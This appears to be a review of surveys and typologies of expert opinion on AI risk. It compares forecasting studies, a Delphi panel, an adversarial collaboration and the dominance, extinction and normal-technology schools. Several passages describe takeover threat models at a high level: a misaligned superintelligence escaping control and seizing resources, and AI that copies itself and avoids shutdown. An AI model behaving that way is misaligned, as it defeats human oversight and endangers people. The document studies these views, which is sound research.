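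The scientists rated the same possible effects of AI as members of the American public had in the 2020 survey. Bao then applied latent class analysis to the ratings of four benefits (to the economy, national security, health and the fight against terrorism) and four risks (inequality, concentrated power, lost liberties and lost jobs). Bao chose a five-class model because it had the lowest BIC and made theoretical sense, and compared its classes with the public's five segments.

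| Segment | View of AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risks, high benefits | 41% | 29% |
| Supportive | High benefits, lower risks | 23% | – |
| Skeptical or negative | High risks, lower benefits | 21% | 33% |
| Tepid | Benefits slightly outweigh risks | – | 24% |
| Ambiguous | Middling risks and benefits | 9% | 8% |
| Indifferent | Fairly low risks and benefits | 6% | 7% |

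Four of the segments appear among both scientists and the public, and the two smallest are about the same size in each group. The clearest difference is that only the scientists include a supportive segment, which reflects greater optimism about benefits rather than less worry about harm. On a seven-point scale, scientists rated the likelihood that AI would strengthen the economy at 5.2, compared with 3.7 for the public, but their ratings for job losses were almost identical, at 5.0 and 5.1.

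The comparison is limited because the surveys were two years apart and Bao grouped scientists and the public in separate analyses, so segments with the same name may not match exactly. Bao recommends that future researchers analyse both groups together, which would show how many scientists and members of the public belong to each segment.

The scientists' segments may also be just regions of two continuous scales, one for risk and one for benefit. The two segments that see high benefits contain 64% of the scientists, and the two that see high risks contain 62%. If these views were unrelated, 40% of scientists (0.64 × 0.62) would see both high benefits and high risks, and Bao found 41%. By the same calculation, 24% would be supportive and 22% skeptical, each within about a point of the actual figure. Bao's regression analysis also found almost no relation between the scientists' overall risk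 and benefit scores. Separate types could still exist, but the segment sizes can be explained without them.

Bao's results don't test Field's two camps, because none of the eight items covered self-preservation, loss of control or extinction. A scientist who expects AI to remain a tool could belong to any of the five segments. The skeptical segment, for example, might include scientists who fear that governments and companies will use obedient AI to take away people's freedom. Scientists in this segment were skeptical about AI's benefits, whereas a "skeptic" in debates about extinction usually doubts the danger.

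The segments differ in their politics and in the policies they favour. The skeptical scientists were the most liberal and the least satisfied with existing regulation, while the supportive ones were the most satisfied. But even the supportive segment slightly disagreed, on average, when Bao asked whether advancing AI quickly was more important than protecting society from its unknown risks. It averaged 2.70 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.29 for the ambivalent segment and 1.83 for the skeptical one.

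## What experts fear, what they forecast, and how the question changes the picture

Two of the largest surveys of AI researchers seem to give very different pictures of how seriously researchers take existential risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a survey from June and July 2024 that asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

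Both results could be true of the same people. A median of 5% means at least half of respondents gave 5% or more. If both samples represented the same population, at least 46% of researchers would put the chance of such a catastrophe at 5% or higher but name something else as their main worry.

The 2023 forecasts record what respondents expected at the time. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had still not published the results when it defended its methods in October 2025.

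### Probability and priority

Suppose Leo puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10% but names misinformation as his main worry. His answers would be inconsistent if he ranked dangers by expected deaths, since a 10% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, but he was asked what worries him. He may see misinformation every day, feel sure it will get worse, and suspect that his own work contributes to it. Extinction may seem remote or beyond his influence. He may even think that misinformation will stop governments from dealing with the larger danger.

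Maya names extinction as her main worry because so much is at stake, though she puts its chance at only 1%. Researchers who sort people by their main worry will put Maya in the existential-risk group and leave Leo out, while those who sort by probability, with a cut-off at 5%, will do the reverse.

Leo's 10% could also mean less than it appears to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one known side and possibly on three others. A person could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, but might answer 4/6 when asked whether one could. Similarly, a researcher who writes "10%" may expect extinction in one case out of ten, or may only be unable to rule it out.

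People who seldom think about small probabilities may also choose a convenient number. AI Impacts acknowledges an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". But it argues that someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a good reply to the idea that every 5% stands for a tiny number, but it doesn't show that the people who wrote 5% had thought hard about it.

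AI Impacts also concedes that, anecdotally, AI researchers often seem more concerned about other problems than about extinction, so researchers like Leo may be common. A survey could measure how common they are by asking every respondent for both a probability and a main worry.

### How 3,718 answers became a list

The 3.4% depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers. They did this by hand, assigning each answer up to three of 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%), while existential risk ranked 16th.

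With so many categories, no single worry could easily dominate, and the ranking depends on how the researchers divided the answers. They counted "alignment and control", at 4.0%, separately from existential risk. Together, the two would account for up to 7.4% of answers, enough to overtake jobs. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12.0%, more than any single category. However, some of those answers have little to do with catastrophe, and combining the four categories about how people use AI gives nearly 25%.

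By any count, most researchers named something other than loss of control, but 3% is the lowest defensible figure for the share who named it. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that this figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

In the same survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype worried 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Beliefs about capability and risk are therefore related, as the idea of a worldview implies, but about 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable still named something other than existential risk or alignment.

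Those believers were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so the same belief about capability goes with both more fear of catastrophe and more enthusiasm for speed. Perhaps some researchers dread AGI and others look forward to it, but O'Donovan and colleagues did not look for such groups. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A list of main worries is weak support for that, because Leo would appear on it as having an ordinary concern about misinformation.

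### The argument over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object to forecasting surveys in general. They argue that these surveys treat researchers as though they had privileged access to the future, hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are, and leave no room for people who would describe the risks differently. They add that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk.

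AI Impacts agrees that experts' predictions are unreliable and often change with the wording of the question, but it defends asking for them on two grounds. First, the answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, so they may as well hear informed ones.

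It also denies that worried researchers inflated the result by volunteering. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. This is strong evidence that campaigners did not dominate the sample, but it also makes it harder to treat 5% as a considered judgement.

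The two teams' response rates are closer than AI Impacts' comparison suggests. AI Impacts compares its own rate of 15% with 4% for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, but the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% includes only people in the final analysis. Of the 99,516 researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited, 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it, compared with 15% and 14% for AI Impacts' forecasting survey. AI Impacts still had the higher rate, and paying respondents probably helped, since the other team offered no payment. AI Impacts also complains that the other team excluded a fifth of completed surveys. The team did so because it kept only surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form.

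A higher response rate would not reconcile the two results, because the teams asked about different things. Critics of forecasting surveys are right that a median probability is a poor guide to what researchers care about. Asking researchers for their one main worry is an equally poor way to learn what they consider possible.

### Where researchers and the public differ

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the public largely agree about harms. They gave researchers a list of harms that Britain's Office for National Statistics had used in a 2023 public survey. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next concern was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

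The two groups disagreed much more about benefits. Less than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public.

The agreement on harms covers only the top three items on a ready-made list, and it comes from comparing researchers from 92 countries with the public of one country. The public survey did not include the open-ended question, so it is unknown whether 3% of the public would also have named existential risk.

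In 2025 Bao and two co-authors published an analysis of how scientists and the public see AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks, high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

As in Bao's 2022 dissertation, scientists differed from the public mainly in expecting more good from AI. But the sizes of the profiles are not robust. The new analysis evidently uses the same survey of scientists as the dissertation, yet it puts roughly three times as many of them in the ambiguous group and about half as many in the sceptical one.

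In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the public with 1,013 AI experts. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the experts were more optimistic but that both groups wanted more regulation.

Comparing answers to different questions can create an apparent gap between experts and the public. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared job loss from AI, about nine times the share of researchers who named jobs as a worry. But the Americans could report more than one fear, and 56% also feared becoming mentally dependent on AI, while the researchers had to pick a single worry. Much of the difference could disappear if both groups answered the same question.

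On some questions the public is less pessimistic than experts. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 35% among the public, 62% among AI experts, and 70% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Experts can therefore think a major AI disaster is more likely than the public does and still expect AI to do more good overall.

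### How bad, how soon, and how capable

Experts' answers depend heavily on the size of the disaster they are asked about. In the same survey, run in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. It asked experts to suppose either that AI progresses slowly and is still a capable assistant in 2030, or that it progresses rapidly and by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

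| Assumed progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians show how people could differ over risk without disagreeing about how dangerous any particular AI would be. Suppose two experts accept both forecasts for 2100 and consider only these two scenarios possible. An expert who thinks rapid progress is 90% likely should put the overall chance of catastrophe at 9.2%, and one who thinks it is 10% likely should put it at 2.8%. A typology that sorted them by their overall forecasts would present a disagreement about capability as one about danger.

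In written comments, forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Someone who expects governments to respond may give a high probability to a disaster that kills 50 people and a very low one to anything larger.

### What a panel average can hide

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives much higher figures for the next five years. The figures come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The team, led from the University of Queensland and MIT, recruited 272 experts in 37 countries. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included academics, policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety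 institutes, and risk specialists from large companies.

In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, from biased decisions to dangerous capabilities. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. Assuming that organisations and governments took no new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing catastrophe by 2030. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

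These figures do not measure extinction risk, because a financial loss can reach the top level without anyone dying. A loss of that size is plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts who assumed rapid progress saw a one-in-four chance that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach at least $93 billion in 2031 alone.

The 18 figures also cannot simply be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. Calculating that eighteen risks of 10% make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely assumes that the risks are independent.

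The larger problem for identifying groups with distinct views is that the percentages are averages. An imaginary panel of 100 people would average 20% if everyone said 20%, but also if 80 people said 5% and 20 said 80%. In the second case, nobody holds the average view, and the median is 5%. A headline that "experts" see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore be true of the average even if most experts see a smaller chance.

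Saeri and colleagues write that experts on the real panel diverged sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the published 95% confidence interval for the average estimate runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, so the standard deviation of their answers on this one must have been between about 14 and 31 percentage points. That spread could reflect two camps or a smooth distribution with a long tail of very worried people. The data are public, so other researchers could check which.

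The study's design makes groups harder to see in two further ways. Experts who see everyone else's answers may move their own towards the middle, whatever they privately think. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so each average comes from a different part of the panel. Specialists in a danger may worry about it more than others, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may already be unusually concerned about it.

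One further question, open to all the experts, asked which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the leading risk had only about twice the support expected by chance. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by expected severity. Part of that difference may come from who answered, but it suggests that even a single panel can rank risks differently by priority and by expected harm.

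The experts agreed much more about who should act than about what will happen. Across most risks, they gave the greatest responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

### Leaders of the field of AI safety

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed those due to attend, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which was also the median answer to most versions of AI Impacts' question.

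People attend such a summit because they have already decided that the danger deserves their time, and often their careers. The organisers warn that the group is self-selected. The 25% figure therefore helps in understanding leaders in AI safety but is almost useless as an estimate of what AI experts believe.

Even within this group, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected date accounted for about 6% of the variation. Some respondents distinguished extinction from disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad.

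Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted the field to devote more effort to preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship. On average, the group leaned slightly towards devoting less effort to preventing AI itself from taking over. The question was about where extra effort should go, and one respondent explained that their answers reflected which problems seemed most neglected. Respondents may therefore have considered an AI takeover an enormous danger and still thought that enough people were working on it.

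### Two groups that tried to persuade each other

If people's forecasts differ because they have not heard the other side's arguments, a long discussion should bring the forecasts closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

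They recruited 11 "sceptics" who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, had recommended many of them.

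Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held regular video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of the population or economy lasting at least a million years.

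| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4%–55% |

The groups hardly converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to political responses to AI rather than to their opponents' arguments. Lack of understanding is a poor explanation for the continued disagreement, since participants could summarise the other side's case well.

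By the end of the project, the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the groups did not overlap. Rosenberg and colleagues had created this gap by recruiting people from the two ends of the range and leaving out the middle. Nearly all the sceptics were also generalist forecasters, while the concerned group consisted of specialists. The project can help explain why people with very different forecasts disagree, but it can't show whether experts in general form two camps.

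Both groups thought AI would probably become highly capable, and they disagreed mainly about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of mental work. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups also differed over how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

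Some of the disagreement came from assumptions that had little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. These differences resemble worldviews more closely than anything in the surveys of researchers' worries, because they link assumptions, standards of evidence and forecasts. *Field* had inferred something similar from correlations, but here participants explained the links themselves.

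*Why They Disagree* (2025) examined arguments that AI's leading proponents and critics made on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that they disagreed mostly about causes and predictions, not moral values. The adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion, although these speakers are no more representative than its 22 forecasters.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the concerned would be reassured if none did. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points,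 by only 1.2 points. Participants also said they would learn a good deal from whether their own peers changed their minds, so some of the difference between the groups may come from whom they trust.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, and the median sceptic saw a 30% chance. A typology based on this question might not have separated the groups at all. The researchers' own summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), emphasises that people within each group also disagreed about which dangers were most likely.

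Several sceptics gave low forecasts but still regarded them as worryingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high, and another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as they would to a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

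## Schools of thought identified from texts and interviews

The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration explained how their assumptions led to their forecasts. Survey answers rarely include this kind of reasoning, but essays and interviews do, so some researchers use them to build typologies. A text can show that a position is coherent and that somebody defends it, but not how many people hold it.

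In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong identified 209 conclusions about existential risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral, but the counts depend on whom Fridman invited and how much each guest talked. Some guests argued in both directions. When the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, both conclusions came from the same guest in 40 pairs. Across all topics, about three quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the researchers' software inferred.

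### Dominance, extinction and replacement

Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' public statements into three "doctrines", which differ on whether AI will become capable enough to overturn the existing economic and political order and, if so, whether its operators can keep it under control. People who think AI won't become that capable hold the replacement doctrine. Those who think it will become that capable hold the dominance doctrine if they think operators can keep control, and the extinction doctrine if they don't.

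Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field, within a few years. They think AI will take over AI research, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead, and will then design weapons that can cheaply disable any rival's defences. They fear that an adversary will build superintelligence first, or that a small group with control of the system will seize power at home. They want their own country to build it first, then use its lead to stop other countries' programmes by force, threats or diplomacy. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner most often for this view.

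People who hold the extinction doctrine expect much the same progress but doubt that anyone will solve alignment in time. They argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence would eventually take resources that people need to live. It might seize power suddenly, or companies and armies might hand over decisions one at a time to keep up with competitors. Cited supporters include Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their remedies have changed. A 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments, and according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a statement from the same organisation in late 2025 called for prohibition.

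People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks while leaving states, markets and humanity in place. One of them, the investor Marc Andreessen, expects rapid growth and new kinds of work. Others fear mass unemployment, manipulation and decisions that nobody is accountable for, and some propose a universal basic income or higher taxes on capital.

This last category holds the people who fit neither of the other two. It includes optimists and pessimists, as well as people who expect modest automation and people who expect almost no paid work to survive. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that it is the most varied of the three.

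The typology also sorts statements better than it sorts people. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appears under all three doctrines. The paper cites his essay on export controls under dominance, his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe under extinction, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on AI's benefits, under both replacement and dominance. The paper names Aschenbrenner, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Yann LeCun as examples of experts who fit a single doctrine fairly cleanly.

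Two of the four authors work for ControlAI and two for Conjecture, organisations that campaign about the dangers of superintelligence. Those affiliations may have influenced where they drew the boundaries between doctrines. They give people who fear extinction a separate doctrine but group people who fear mass unemployment with people who fear very little. Their descriptions may still be accurate, and they present the other doctrines' arguments in some detail. They don't explain how they chose the statements, so readers can't check whether a different selection would have produced different doctrines.

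### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor broadly fit the replacement doctrine, but their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a more specific theory. They describe "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how people should treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

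Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects of AI to take decades, even if capabilities improve quickly. Researchers must invent a method, companies must build products with it, people must learn to use the products, and organisations and laws must adapt. Each of these steps can happen only so fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

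They conclude that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. This makes the theory hard to test with news about capabilities, though they say what would count against it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself.

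Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy for catastrophic risks is resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could help hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws, or improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to denying most people access to powerful models, because such a restriction fails everywhere once somebody gets around it.

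### What the two sides agree on

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replied to this theory by predicting that within 2 to 10 years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement that makes the supposed limits on its abilities irrelevant.

Yet when members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, they found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) then listed 11 points on which the teams agree. Both think AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Both also think strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

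The schools disagree about whether strong AGI is near. In November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require long experience in the real world as well as laboratory work, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Both teams also want developers to be open about safety measures, independent auditors to test models, and governments to protect whistleblowers and watch for a secret "intelligence explosion". Neither would let current AI control critical systems. But they disagree about alignment, which the *AI 2027* team considers essential for strong AGI and Narayanan and Kapoor consider one useful defence among several.

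A survey about the next three years, or about audits and transparency, would therefore put these opponents in the same group. Researchers would have to separate them by asking what will happen after AI can do most AI research, which many members of the public may never have considered.

### Rival readings of technological history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, attribute much of the disagreement about AI's future, even among people who examine the same systems, to beliefs about how technology changes over long periods. They distinguish "transformationalists", who think AGI could soon arrive and transform society, from a more varied camp of sceptics. Strong transformationalists consider the transformation inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Transformationalists may expect the change to be good or bad, so they include supporters of both the dominance and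 extinction doctrines.

According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technological progress follows, which are questions that technical expertise can't settle. The transformationalist answer to the last question predates computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams inferred a general law of acceleration from the doubling of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the 1980s and 1990s, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued that accelerating progress, self-improving machines and competition between people would lead to superhuman intelligence.

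Early growth can be consistent with very different futures. Suppose a technology's performance starts at 1 and doubles every year. It reaches 32 after five years, 1,024 after ten and 32,768 after 15. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000, it reaches 31 after five years, too close to 32 for anyone to tell the two curves apart confidently, but only 506 after ten and 970 after 15.

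The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off in this way, but argues that a new one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, makes the prediction only on the condition that current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Judging whether another curve will follow the present one depends as much on how one reads history as on what one knows about computers.

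The argument explains why experts with similar technical knowledge can disagree, and it fits the adversarial collaboration, in which sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly. But part of the dispute can be tested with evidence. Researchers can measure how much AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, and the two teams behind the joint statement are working on measures that would distinguish between the futures they expect.

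*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a set of remarks to a historians' roundtable, argues that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". *AI 2027* also predicts fairly gradual adoption before strong AGI, so this observation doesn't help decide between its view and Narayanan and Kapoor's.

### Seventeen AI safety experts

Interviews can reveal opinions that people have never published. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about what human-level AI would look like, how it could cause an existential catastrophe and what the field should do. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, which is unsurprising because McLean selected them from that field.

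On other questions, participants agreed less than the popular image of the field suggests. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble an improved version of the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Eight emphasised technical solutions, such as safety tests and methods of supervising capable systems. Seven emphasised regulation, but two others were unenthusiastic about it.

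These numbers are minimums because McLean did not raise every subject with every person. The eight who neither endorsed nor rejected the takeover story may have held any view of it.

Some of the experts feared catastrophes that don't fit the standard story of a superintelligence with hostile goals. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%, but saw about a 5% chance that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power. She favoured open-source AI as a remedy. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems embedded in banks and courts would fail to follow social and legal rules, so that people would lose trust in institutions and the economy would collapse.

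The main objection to the study concerns who took part. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, but none of its staff were available when McLean invited them. A reader commenting on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, the online introduction to the study, objected that most participants worked for leading AI companies, for the funder Open Philanthropy or for people close to them. The commenter considered this group generally more optimistic than people at organisations such as MIRI and Conjecture. McLean had already warned that the sample was not necessarily representative, but its makeup still limits what the counts can show. The three doctrines have nearly the opposite problem, because two of their four authors work at Conjecture.

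Another reader noticed that the interviewees' complaints about their own field seemed to come from two opposing halves. One wanted the field to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, and to stop advocating a pause. The other wanted it to be more independent of AI companies and to pay more attention to policy.

The interviews cast doubt on this division, since Adam Gleave and Holly Elmore each made complaints from both halves. Gleave disliked long, abstract arguments and wanted more voices independent of the companies. Elmore criticised the field's insularity and its neglect of public outreach and government.

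### The schools compared

| School | Capability | Risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence within years, under its operators' control | A rival builds it first, or a small group seizes power | Build it first, then stop or limit rivals |
| Extinction | Superintelligence within years, beyond anyone's control | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | Solve alignment first; pause or prohibit development |
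| Replacement | AI automates some or most work but leaves states and markets in place | From few serious harms to mass unemployment | Varies, up to a basic income and taxes on capital |
| Normal technology | Transformative effects over decades | Accidents, misuse, inequality and concentrated power | Resilience, audits and transparency |
| *AI 2027* authors | Strong AGI probably within a decade of 2025 | Superhuman AI escapes control | Solve alignment; prevent secret development |
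| Most common views among McLean's interviewees | Human-level AI that resembles improved language models | Misaligned AI seizes control | Technical research, safety tests and regulation |

The remedy column is least certain for the three doctrines, because Amadori and colleagues define them by what people predict and say only that different policies will probably follow. The table omits Fisher and Severini's camps because they differ only over capability.

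### Expecting superintelligence and opposing a pause

A person who expects superintelligence soon and opposes a pause because a rival would win fits the dominance doctrine, but people can hold the same two views for other reasons. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share a worldview in which superintelligence overcomes every social and organisational obstacle. The executives look forward to a century of progress in a few years, while the critics want to slow AI down. Because the two groups hold much the same beliefs about capability, those beliefs can't explain why they disagree about what to do.

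Someone could also share Yudkowsky's fear of losing control of AI but reject his remedy because they think a pause would make matters worse. Three of McLean's interviewees thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and only one supported it. Belrose argued that a pause would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on weak models, push other research into places with looser rules, and make progress more sudden once the pause ended. The extinction package therefore also depends on the belief that a pause would work, which is in neither the capability column nor the risk column.

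### Doubting superintelligence and wanting strict rules

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, rejects both panic about rogue AI and utopian hype, arguing that they misdirect public concern and hinder effective regulation. Sinha treats doubt about superintelligence as a reason to regulate AI better, so a typology that assumed sceptics want few rules would misclassify this view.

People who accept the normal technology view of the economy can still disagree about AI's risks. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that such restrictions would be costly and hard to enforce,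 partly because adversaries can match the leading models within months. But they also explain why Thompson's position is coherent. Slow adoption protects jobs because employers have to reorganise work before they can replace anyone, but an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adapt.

"Strict regulation" also means different things to different people. Thompson wants limits on dangerous models. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that the normal technology argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. Someone could oppose a licence for training large models but support heavy penalties for companies whose products impersonate people. A single question about whether AI needs more regulation wouldn't reveal both positions.

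### A survey to test the packages

In the simplest survey, researchers would ask whether superintelligence will arrive within ten years, whether people would lose control of it, and whether governments should halt its development. A supporter of the replacement doctrine would answer no to all three. A supporter of the dominance doctrine would answer yes, no, no, and a supporter of the extinction doctrine would answer yes to all three. In the first section, 100 people spread evenly along a scale of concern produced four patterns of answers, including these three. So even if every respondent gave one of these three patterns, researchers could not tell whether respondents held three distinct doctrines or differed only in how concerned they were.

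It would help to add a fourth question, on whether our own country should build superintelligence before its rivals do. Supporters of dominance would say yes, and the other two groups would say no. If the three groups formed a single scale of concern, supporters of dominance would be in the middle, and no single cutoff could separate them from both other groups. A fifth question, on strict rules for current uses of AI, would identify people like Sinha.

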